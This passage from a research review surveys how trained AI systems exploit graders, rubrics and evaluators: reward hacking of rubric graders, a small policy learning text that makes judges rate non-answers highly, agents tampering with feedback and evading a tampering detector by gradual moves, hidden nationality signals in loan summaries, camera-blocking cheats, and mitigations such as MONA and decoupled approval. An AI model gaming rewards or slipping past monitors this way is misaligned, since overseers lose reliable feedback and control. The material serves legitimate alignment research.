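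It would also allow some obvious tricks. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers. On some trials, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify the choice. They failed to report the swap in 91% of 200 trials. A person can defend the answer she rejected without any change in her values, but the procedure still deceives her. It may also change her values later. Wu did not test for lasting effects, but cites earlier experiments in which swapped choices between faces affected later choices, and reversed political answers affected how people intended to vote.

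Accuracy looks like a better criterion, but the evidence as a whole also has to be representative. If accuracy is the test, labelers learn from the crash video when the car really is likely to crash, and are misled when it isn't. But one car may have driven safely on Monday and crashed on Tuesday, and a true video of either day could leave a false impression.

Dandekar and colleagues instead treat the ideal beliefs as those that lead to the best trained system. In their simulations, accurate beliefs usually did best, but not always. When the simulated agent moved at random 10% of the time, labels based on the belief that it never did so led to a better average score (3.11) than labels based on the truth (1.47). A developer who cared only about results would therefore sometimes have a reason to mislead labelers. Accuracy also gives little guidance where the facts are not in dispute. The two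 professionals who relaxed their rule knew which entities were proper nouns but still had to decide how many were enough.

Perhaps, then, an evaluator should be able to accept the change once she knows how it came about. Wu's swaps would probably fail this test, and open training would probably pass. But it matters when she is asked. Bob, who disliked conspiracy theories until a recommender system converted him, would approve of his conversion afterwards. Asking in advance avoids that problem but creates another, because people often can't predict what they will learn. As one of Shankar and colleagues' participants put it, "it's hard to know until you see it." An evaluator can still agree in advance to a process, such as reading a random sample of answers, but that agreement doesn't cover a sample chosen to make her lenient.

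Another criterion, then, is how the influence was selected. Suppose an assistant correctly tells a physician that nicotine patches are safer than she thought, and she then approves more of its answers. If it would have told her just as readily about evidence against its usual advice, it has taught her something, even though its scores went up. But if training had removed every lesson that lowered its scores, her standard would end up one-sided even if every remaining lesson were true. This criterion is close to unriggability, because it allows her standard to change, but not in a direction the assistant chooses.

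Asking whether someone selected the material to favor an outcome is not enough, since random misinformation favors nobody and evaluators learn nothing from it. Asking also whether the evidence is representative separates most of the cases. Nothing suggests that anyone chose what Arena's voters read in order to make them lenient. The relaxed rule about proper nouns is still debatable, but for reasons other than how the outputs were selected. The delivery game is harder to judge because its designers, though open about the method they taught, chose it to suit an algorithm. They note that developers may want people to follow a particular method because it makes learning more efficient. Physicians trained to grade in whatever way a reward model learns most easily could fairly object that the method has little to do with what helps patients.

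### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows an optimizer learning to shift evaluators' standards in its favor because it was rewarded for shifting them. The models in the Arena study were fixed. The people who revised their criteria were reading outputs that had not been adapted to their reactions through training. In the delivery game and the driving study, the influence came from the researchers.

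Chen and colleagues propose having people use stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers, which would measure the effect of exposure. To test for learned influence, researchers could train two assistants on verdicts from separate groups of physicians. The first assistant would be rewarded for each answer based on the verdicts that followed over the next few weeks, and the second based only on the verdict on that answer. Both groups, and a third that had used neither assistant, would then grade the same saved answers without knowing their source. If the first assistant had learned to influence its physicians' standards, they should be the most lenient toward answers in its style, and the gap should widen as training continued.

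## How reward models and rubric graders inherit evaluators' errors

A developer who worries that physicians' standards will drift can collect their rubrics or labels once and keep the grader or reward model fixed throughout training, so that no answer can lower the standard applied to later ones.

But fixed scoring also preserves whatever the physicians got wrong or left out. A physician who has read fifty answers that open with the same summary might start to discount it, but a fixed grader gives the fiftieth as many points as the first. An optimizer can therefore keep testing answers against the same gaps and repeat whatever scores well.

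### How a mild preference becomes a strong one

Annotators slightly prefer longer answers. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites figures showing that they chose the longer answer 56–63% of the time in public collections of preference labels. Reward models trained on such labels amplified this preference into a strong correlation between length and score. Some of the preference may be justified, because longer answers often contain more information.

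Reinforcement learning can further amplify evaluators' biases. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model reproduces this preference by scoring the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. The policy that best balances reward against a penalty for straying from the starting model, weighted by β, multiplies that model's odds of a long answer by exp(0.41/β). If the starting model wrote long answers half the time and β = 0.1, the trained policy would write them about 98% of the time. The reward model matches the annotators' 60% preference exactly, so the increase to 98% comes from optimizing the policy for high scores.

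Adding annotators doesn't correct a preference they share. *BA-DPO* (2026) gives the example of annotators who favor answers signed with names from a particular demographic group. Standard training treats such a signature as a sign of quality, however many annotators vote. Annotators may also share working conditions that affect their judgment. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes this as a plausible but unmeasured source of bias in the trained model.

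Rubrics can be exploited in similar ways. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that large rubric collections repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized" across many prompts. A policy that learns to begin every answer with a bulleted summary can satisfy that criterion wherever it appears, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

### Measuring exploitation

As a policy's rubric score rises, some of the gain may be real and some may come from the grader's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two separately. Their reward for an answer is

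R = [Σ *w* · *g* (desirable criteria) + Σ |*w*| · (1 − *g*) (undesirable criteria)] / Σ |*w*| (all criteria)

where *w* is a criterion's weight and *g* is 1 if the grader decides that the criterion describes the answer and 0 if not. This formula pays for avoiding a fault, whereas HealthBench deducts points for committing one. The smoker's rubric had weights of 5, 3 and −6, so an answer that explains the benefit of quitting, never mentions a doctor and doesn't endorse smoking earns (5 + 6)/14, or about 0.79. In the datasets that Mahmoud and colleagues used, every weight was positive, and the reward was simply the share of the total weight that the grader credited.

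Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions with automatically generated rubrics. In each field, one run used a weak, cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no part in training.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the newly credited criteria are worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 13 points' worth, the rate is 65%.

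| Training grader | Agreement with the panel before training (medicine) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, nearly two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that no panel member thought the answers met. The measure is conservative because it counts credit as wrong only when every panel member rejects the criterion. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

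A developer who had checked the weak grader before training would have found that it wrongly credited only 10.3% of all medical criteria. This figure is not directly comparable to the exploitation rate, which covers only newly credited criteria. Still, a grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers that training selects.

HealthBench scores, which were not used in training, followed a similar pattern. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. The panel is not ground truth, although its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

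In 36% of the 53,447 cases where a grader wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several parts and the grader gave credit for meeting only some of them. In 35%, the grader inferred something the answer didn't state. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the precise claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions hardly differed between graders or during training. The policies seem to have found more and more examples of mistakes the graders were already prone to make.

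Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested how much a grader's credit for a criterion depends on the answer. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one of their examples, a patient with a stent asks how often to go back for checkups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion requires the assistant to ask where the patient lives. The assistant says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

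Wrongly crediting one answer can also change how training treats others, because these experiments used the training algorithm GRPO. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, reinforces those that score above the group's average, and discourages those that score below it. Suppose four answers deserve 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, for an average of 0.475. If the grader wrongly adds 0.3 to the worst answer's score, the average rises to 0.55. Training then reinforces the worst answer and discourages the two that deserved 0.5.

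Running a panel of leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no other grader. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how much less probable it finds the same answers when it can't see the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. Within each run, the measure correlated closely with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97), and the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. A developer could use the measure to decide when to stop training. But it measures how closely a policy follows the rubric, so it can't be used to find what the rubric leaves out.

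### Correct grading of an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for omissions in the rubric by asking the panel of three models to compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. They used the medical run with the strong grader, where grading errors were relatively rare. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

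On scales from 1 to 7, the panel rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness. It rated them lower on everything else: 0.85 points for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. The researchers suspect that the rubrics' balance caused this pattern. About 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether claims are true or require something to be absent. A rubric's author can list what a good answer about smoking should mention, but not every way an answer can ramble or mislead.

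The trained model's answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, because nobody tested the effect of changing the balance of the rubrics. Physicians also did not judge which set of answers was better. The panel may itself prefer short answers, though that would not explain the lower marks for factual correctness.

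*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal but attributes it to the way rubrics add up points. Under a weighted sum, a policy can make up for missing an essential criterion by collecting points for easy extras. One policy trained this way answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. In another reply, the advice to call 911 came only after 2,165 characters.

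The study tested this incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

They then trained models on the same medical criteria, combined in different ways. In the grouped version, the policy gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a group contains two easy criteria that the policy meets 90% of the time and a hard one that it meets 20% of the time, all independently. If the criteria are summed with equal weights, the same improvement on any of them raises the expected reward equally. If they are grouped, a small improvement on the hard criterion raises the expected reward in proportion to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81,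 while the same improvement on an easy one raises it in proportion to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

In the table, coverage is the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, and appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. The complete method also rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points.

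| Medical model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Complete method | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing the wording of the criteria, so the weighted sum was part of the problem. Shortening the answers recovered almost nothing. But even the complete method finished 17 points below the untrained model, so the explanation that Mahmoud and colleagues proposed could still account for much of the loss. The study added the canceling conditions because no criterion forbade burying the key advice or recommending a needless test.

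The effect also varied by field. Under a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers could not explain the rise.

### Graders that reason

If weak graders are easy to exploit, a natural remedy is to have them reason in writing before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with a large model, gpt-oss-120b, in the role of the ideal evaluator. They trained smaller graders to reproduce its scores, some with written reasoning and some without, and then trained policies against each grader.

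With every grader that didn't use reasoning, the policies earned higher and higher scores from the grader they trained against but eventually lower ones from the large model. Bigger graders only delayed the decline. Policies trained against reasoning graders also earned higher scores from the large model, and those scores rose steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that the most successful policy, which started from Llama-3.1-8B, had largely stopped doing what users asked. It had learned to write text that led graders to rate this failure highly, and did so consistently in more than 100 examples. The large model still rated such answers highly after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern. The method also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with a different grader, GPT-4.1. In creative writing, GPT-4.1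 preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put this small model ahead of several much larger ones.

This result limits what a stronger reference grader can establish. Mahmoud and colleagues detect exploitation by looking for credits that the training grader gives and better graders reject, so they miss answers that both wrongly credit. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have given a warning either. One reasoning grader matched the large model's scores slightly less well than the largest grader without reasoning did (85.9 against 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement).

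Policies trained against the reasoning graders fooled the large model only if the graders had learned to imitate its written reasoning. When the graders had trained on its scores alone, the policies fooled their own grader but not the large model. One explanation is that a grader that closely imitates an evaluator copies its errors along with its skills, so outputs that fool the grader also fool the evaluator.

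The policies that started from two other models did much worse on Arena-Hard. OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the two graders may share weaknesses. These answers probably would not have fooled people, since the researchers saw through them by reading them, but developers use graders because nobody has time to read every answer.

### Repairing rubrics

Yang, Guo and colleagues have since tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no shortcut earns points every time. Throughout training, they compared the scores from the training grader with those from a stronger one. In their medical run that used all the criteria, the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two widened from 29 to 44 points.

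Randomly dropping half the criteria raised the average score the stronger grader gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Scores still declined after their peak, but less steeply, with a fall of 16.4 points instead of 21.5 in science. Random removal reduces the benefit of specializing in one criterion, but it can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

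*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria before training starts. A language model writes an answer that satisfies the whole rubric but has a defect. In separate steps, the same model confirms the defect and revises the rubric to catch it. In a simple example, the rubric checks only that the answer names the capital of France, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia earns full marks. The revised rubric also checks the continent.

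After up to seven rounds of repair, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. However, because one model does all three jobs, any flaw it fails to identify will survive every round.

Fan and Yoon revise the rubric during training instead. For each criterion, they score whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content and has supporting evidence, then cap the credit at the lowest of the three scores. After each stage of training, they reword unclear criteria and give more weight to those the policy often fails. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 13.0 for accuracy on HealthBench's hardest cases, compared with 10.6 with a fixed rubric and 8.8 before training. When they restarted training with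 the finished rubric, the model reached only 9.0. They ran each configuration once, but the result suggests that a rubric suited to a policy's late mistakes may not help much early in training.

Frequently revising a rubric brings back the problem that a fixed rubric was supposed to solve. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that updating the rubric and the policy together can create feedback loops and make the criteria drift. Fan and Yoon guard against this by accepting a new wording only if it preserves the original requirement and brings the grades closer to those of a reference panel. The revised rubric can then be only as good as the original requirements and the panel.

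### Correct verdicts that spread a bias

The failures so far came from a grader giving credit by mistake or a rubric leaving something out. Training can also spread a fault when every evaluator honestly picks the better answer. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes how this can happen when annotators compare answers that the policy itself wrote and record which one they chose but not why.

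Suppose an assistant's careful answers to smokers always recommend a particular brand of nicotine patch, while its careless answers mention no brand. An honest physician comparing them will choose the careful answers, even if she dislikes the advertising. Her choices fit equally well with her valuing care or valuing the brand, so a reward model trained on them may learn to reward both to some degree.

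An earlier experiment suggests why optimizers find such features quickly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave graders a known bias by adding a bonus whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as certain words. Before exploitation began, they measured how strongly each feature was associated with doing the task well, using an odds ratio (1 means no association). On medical prompts, the policy began to exploit a feature with a ratio of 1.02 at about step 68 and one with a ratio of 0.57 at about step 460. On general instructions, it began at step 116 for a ratio of 1.09 and at step 478 for a ratio of 0.53. The pattern rests on only six cases, and in two other runs the policy never exploited the bias. Still, a feature that tends to appear in good answers becomes more common as the answers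 improve, so training has more opportunities to reward it.

Hahm and colleagues used a harmless bias, frequent use of the word "AI". They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it tended to write either a good answer that used "AI" often or a poor answer that didn't use it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. Only the best answer contained "AI" in 41.21% of pairs, while only the worst did in 0.12%.

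Training on these pairs raised the share of answers containing the word from 0.194 to 1.00, both with reinforcement learning against a reward model and with a method that learns directly from the labels.

In pairs of answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one *without* the word 79.4% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one *with* the word 76.9% of the time. The reward model learned the opposite preference even though every label reflected GPT-4.1's actual judgment.

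People made the same choices when Hahm and colleagues asked 20 participants to each pick the best and worst of four answers to 50 prompts. In 36.05% of cases, the best answer contained the word and the worst did not. The reverse was true in 1.31% of cases. When only one of the two contained the word, it was the one picked as best about 96% of the time.

### Why an unbiased reward model doesn't help

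Since the reward model's error came from the labels, a developer might use one that was not trained on them. Hahm and colleagues tried four well-regarded public reward models, all of which gave higher scores to answers without the word when the content was similar. But when they used each model to pick the best of several answers from the altered policy, the chosen answer contained the word more often as the number of answers grew.

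The nicotine patch example shows why. Suppose half of the assistant's answers are careful and name the brand, and the other half are careless and don't. A reward model gives careful answers 8 points and careless ones 4, and correctly deducts a point for advertising, so a careful answer that names the brand scores 7 and still beats a careless one. The best of four answers will then advertise the brand about 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), compared with 50% for the assistant's ordinary answers, even though the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

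Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Nike and a tendency toward self-preservation. Picking the best of several answers amplified all nine. They also varied how the word "AI" related to quality.

| Setting | Share of answers containing "AI" |
|---|---|
| Training on the labels | 19.4% → 100% |
| Best of 16 answers | 20% → 60% |
| Best of 16, without the "can you" trigger | 45.4% → 97.2% |
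| Best of 16, when answers with the word are only slightly better | 11.0% → 33.2% |
| Best of 16, when answers with the word are no better | No increase |
| Unaltered 4-billion-parameter model, trained on the biased labels | 10.0% → 21.4% |
| Unaltered 3-billion-parameter model, trained on the biased labels | 11.0% → 15.0% |

The bias spread only when it was correlated with quality, but a slight advantage was enough. In the last two rows, the word had no link to quality in the answers of the models being trained, so the increase came from the labels alone. This increase was much smaller than the one in the main experiment, which suggests that most of the main effect arose because the altered policy produced few good answers without the word.

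### Repeated relabeling

A developer who noticed the problem might collect new labels during training, so that evaluators can react to the policy's new behavior. Hahm and colleagues tried this for five rounds. In each new round, the best policy so far wrote four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them. The researchers added the pairs from these rankings to the earlier ones, trained a new reward model and restarted training from the initial policy.

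The bias spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It slowed in the fourth, and the fifth round largely suppressed it. By then the best policies used the word in almost every answer, so both answers in most new pairs contained it. Those pairs can teach a reward model about quality but provide no basis for scoring the word higher, and they gradually outweighed the misleading pairs from the first round.

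However, quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round. Each round restarted from a policy whose good answers contained the word, so a reward model that suppressed the bias also suppressed good answers. Three reward models designed to resist irrelevant features showed the same tradeoff. With two of them, at most 59% and 67% of answers were biased, but the trained policies beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time. With the third, the policy won more than 90% of the time, but every answer contained the word.

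Relabeling works better when the policy can already produce good answers without the bias, because evaluators can then choose them. In this experiment, such answers were rare.

### Could it happen by itself?

Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked bias to quality by having a language model write accurate, safe answers full of the word "AI" and unhelpful or harmful answers without it. They say nobody knows whether such a link arises in ordinary training. The experiment doesn't show a policy creating one by itself, and none of the policies had to know they were in training, so "tampering" suggests more intent than there was.

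Weaker links probably do arise. Length may be one, because an answer that covers more points is usually longer. Hahm and colleagues also cite evidence that reward models trained to prefer truthful statements can pick up a political bias. When they mixed ordinary preference data with pairs in which only the preferred answer contained the word, a 5% share of such pairs was enough to amplify the bias about as much as the original labels had, but 3% was not. An accidental link would therefore not have to affect most of the data, but it would have to be fairly consistent. Nobody has measured how often the features developers worry about, such as brand promotion, meet that condition.

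Although the experiment is artificial, it shows that honest and independent evaluators are not enough. The policy affected the outcome only through the answers it offered for comparison. It did not choose its evaluators, change their standards or alter what they reported. With the public reward models, the scoring process was uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, because nothing the policy wrote could change the standard.

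Physicians can't vote for careful, ad-free advice if nobody shows it to them, no matter how many physicians are asked. A developer could write pairs of answers that differ only in the brand name, but someone would have to suspect the brand name first. GPT-4.1's verdicts on similar pairs suggest that evaluators can reject a bias when they have that choice. *BA-DPO* proposes a correction for biases that annotators share, but it has the same limit because it works only on attributes that developers declare.

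## Training methods that remove the reward for influencing evaluators

A developer cannot stop an assistant's answers from influencing the evaluators who read them, but can choose which of the evaluators' judgments count in training and which answers get credit for them. Several methods use this choice to avoid rewarding influence, though none fully handles the influence of a single persuasive answer.

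### Scoring by what evaluators would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any scoring process uninfluenceable, and they illustrate the idea with a note in an envelope. Suppose a system has to do well by whatever standard is on the note. The system can't change a note someone wrote an hour ago, but if someone will write the note in an hour, the system can write its own first. If the standard is instead what people *would have* written had they never switched the system on, forging a note doesn't help, because the forgery is no evidence of what they would have written.

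To apply this, a developer picks a default policy *d* that represents the system leaving its evaluators alone. For each possible set of facts *μ*, the new process considers what would have happened under the default and which standard R the original process would then have chosen:

P(R | *μ*) = Σ P(*h* | *d*, *μ*) · P(R | *h*), summed over all complete histories *h*

The system's actual behavior does not appear on the right-hand side, so it can't change the standard.

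Armstrong and colleagues tested this in the grid where an agent can ask its parents about a career. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual standard was whatever she would say. The agent lost 0.1 points for each step.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent, by its own scoring | Ordinary agent, by the mother's standard | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
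| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers, each equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent could already predict the mother's answer, but it wasted steps walking to her because the banker's standard applied only once she had given it. In the third row, it asked the father because he was closer, and pursued the wrong career whenever the mother would have disagreed with him.

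The counterfactual agent did well partly because the researchers defined the mother's answer as correct. If the default policy had led to the father, his answer would have been the standard. The method stops the system from choosing its evaluator, but the developer still chooses one by setting the default policy.

The grid also avoids the hardest part of the problem, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that the agent knows the relevant probabilities, and it has only four combinations of answers to consider. A hospital would have to work out what a physician would have said in October about a smoker's plan if she had not been reading the assistant's answers since March, and nobody can observe that verdict.

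The hospital could record her standard in March, but evaluators often discover their criteria only while grading. It could ask physicians who have never used the assistant, but they might not share her views, and they would become hard to find if the assistant were popular. It could also train a model to predict the verdict she would have given without the assistant's influence, but the assistant could then exploit the model's errors.

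Even a perfect estimate would fix only the physician's standard. She would still apply it to what the assistant told her, so a false claim about a test result could lead her to give a high verdict. The formal version avoids this because it applies its standards to the complete record of what the system did and observed, which a physician rarely sees.

### Asking about an action the system did not take

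Another approach accepts that evaluators will be influenced and tries to keep the influence from favoring any particular action. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) draw two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The system carries out one, and a supervisor gives feedback on the other. Training then uses that feedback to make the evaluated action more or less likely.

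Suppose a hospital's AI assistant can either explain a smoker's treatment options, which the supervising physician considers worth 1 point, or send the physician a flattering message, which she considers worth 0. The flattery lifts her mood so much that she adds 5 points to whatever she scores next. If she scores the action the assistant took, explaining earns 1 point and flattering earns 5, so training teaches the assistant to flatter her. With decoupled approval, the action she scores is chosen independently of the action the assistant takes, so all four combinations of action taken and action scored can occur.

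| Action she scores | Score if the assistant explained | Score if it flattered her | Average if each is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Flattering | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Flattery still inflates her scores, but by the same amount in both rows. If the assistant flatters her a fraction *p* of the time, explaining earns 1 + 5*p* on average and flattering earns 5*p*. Explaining therefore earns 1 point more whatever *p* is, so training makes flattery less common.

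Uesato and colleagues prove a general version of this result for policy gradients, which are algorithms that strengthen actions according to the feedback on them. If tampering adds the same amount to the feedback whichever action the supervisor scores, the average update is the same as it would be with honest feedback, even if the supervisor doesn't notice the tampering.

They tested the method in REALab, where the agent can move the blocks that represent its feedback. The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent observed ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

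| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

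Q-learning is an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. The last row is a benchmark, since an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks still disturbed them in 6% of episodes.

Training on approval, even without decoupling, produced most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning. The supervisor's approval already reflected an action's long-term consequences, so training could ignore later feedback, and the agents had no reason to seek out the blocks. Agents trained on ordinary approval still tampered with blocks they came across on their way to the apples, but decoupling reduced this tampering too.

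The tampering detector was a neural network that deducted points from the agent when it detected signs of tampering and ended the episode when its estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. The detector caught all tampering by an agent that had trained without it. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without ending the episode 46% of the time.

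These results depend on an unusually good supervisor. Uesato and colleagues used a network trained on the task's true rewards, whereas a real application would need human supervisors. They also consider their assumption about tampering too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only the feedback given to those same actions.

Suppose the assistant's message persuades the physician that such messages are good practice, so she adds 5 points only when she scores a message. Explaining now earns 1 point and messaging earns 5*p*, where *p* is the probability that the assistant sends a message. Training still discourages messages if the assistant sends them less than 20% of the time, but encourages them if it sends them more often. Uesato and colleagues suggest that decoupling may still work when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough,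 but they leave the proof to future work.

Chatbots present a further difficulty because a physician has to read an answer to score it, whereas the supervisor in REALab could score a movement without the agent making it. A persuasive answer therefore affects the physician whether or not the assistant also sends it to the smoker.

One way to remove the reward for influencing evaluators is to train only on outputs that no supervisor has seen. Uesato and colleagues describe an earlier proposal of this kind for question-answering systems. The method could work for predictions, such as whether a smoker will have quit in six months, because a hospital can seal the prediction and check it later. It can't work for advice, because advice has no effect until someone reads it.

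### Rewarding each step on its own

A hospital's AI assistant might draft the checklist that physicians will use to judge its treatment plan, and then write the plan. Suppose a physician gives a thorough checklist a score of 0.9 and an easy one 0.8, and the plan then scores 0.6 on the thorough checklist or 1.0 on the easy one. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two scores, so it favors the easy checklist by 1.8 to 1.5. If training rewards each step only with the score for that step, it favors the thorough checklist by 0.9 to 0.8.

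Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training systems in this second way. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimization is myopic because a step gets no credit for later rewards. The approval looks further ahead, because an overseer scores each step partly on how useful they expect it to be later:

score for a step = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of its later usefulness

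The assistant can therefore still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the checklist problem with Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned points for correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The rewards for each step were the same under both methods, and the pattern held across ten runs of each.

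In another task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had generated the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably but questioned the same finances when the applicant was English. With MONA, changing the nationality made little difference to the model's performance.

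Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the approval it receives now, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. If the assistant convinces the physician that its easy checklist deserves 0.95, MONA reinforces that checklist too.

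Developers can reduce this risk by making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. A physician may spot a misleading sentence in a short reply but miss it in a twenty-page treatment plan. Farquhar and colleagues also note that this kind of exploitation can become more likely when the system explains its action before the overseer scores it. However, a physician may need that explanation to judge an unfamiliar treatment.

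The overseer's approval also has to be a prediction rather than a measured result. When the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment of a loan summary with the result of giving the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-making model, the hidden signals returned. The summarizing model could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it learned to influence the frozen copy. Similarly, a hospital that rated checklists by how well plans later scored on them would again reward easy checklists.

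A follow-up study, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), examined what happens when a model has to learn the approval. In the task, which comes from the original study, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can score twice by first blocking the camera that watches the hole. In the original data, agents with ordinary training used this trick in 91.5% of episodes, while agents trained using MONA with perfect approval behaved as intended in 99.9%.

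Heath trained classifiers to predict whether an action belonged to intended or cheating behavior, and used the difference between the two predictions as approval. The best run never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, so the agent may have learned too little either to cheat or to behave as intended. The result therefore doesn't show whether learned approval would stay safe in a more capable agent.

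### Keeping some signals out of training

Developers can often detect bad behavior, for example with a scanner for malicious code, and could penalize it during training. A system can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by becoming harder to catch, and both earn the same reward. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to selecting for bacteria that resist antibiotics. They imagine an agent that makes money by sending malicious software and learns to compress the code so that a scanner misses it. The REALab agent that moved its blocks a little at a time had learned something similar.

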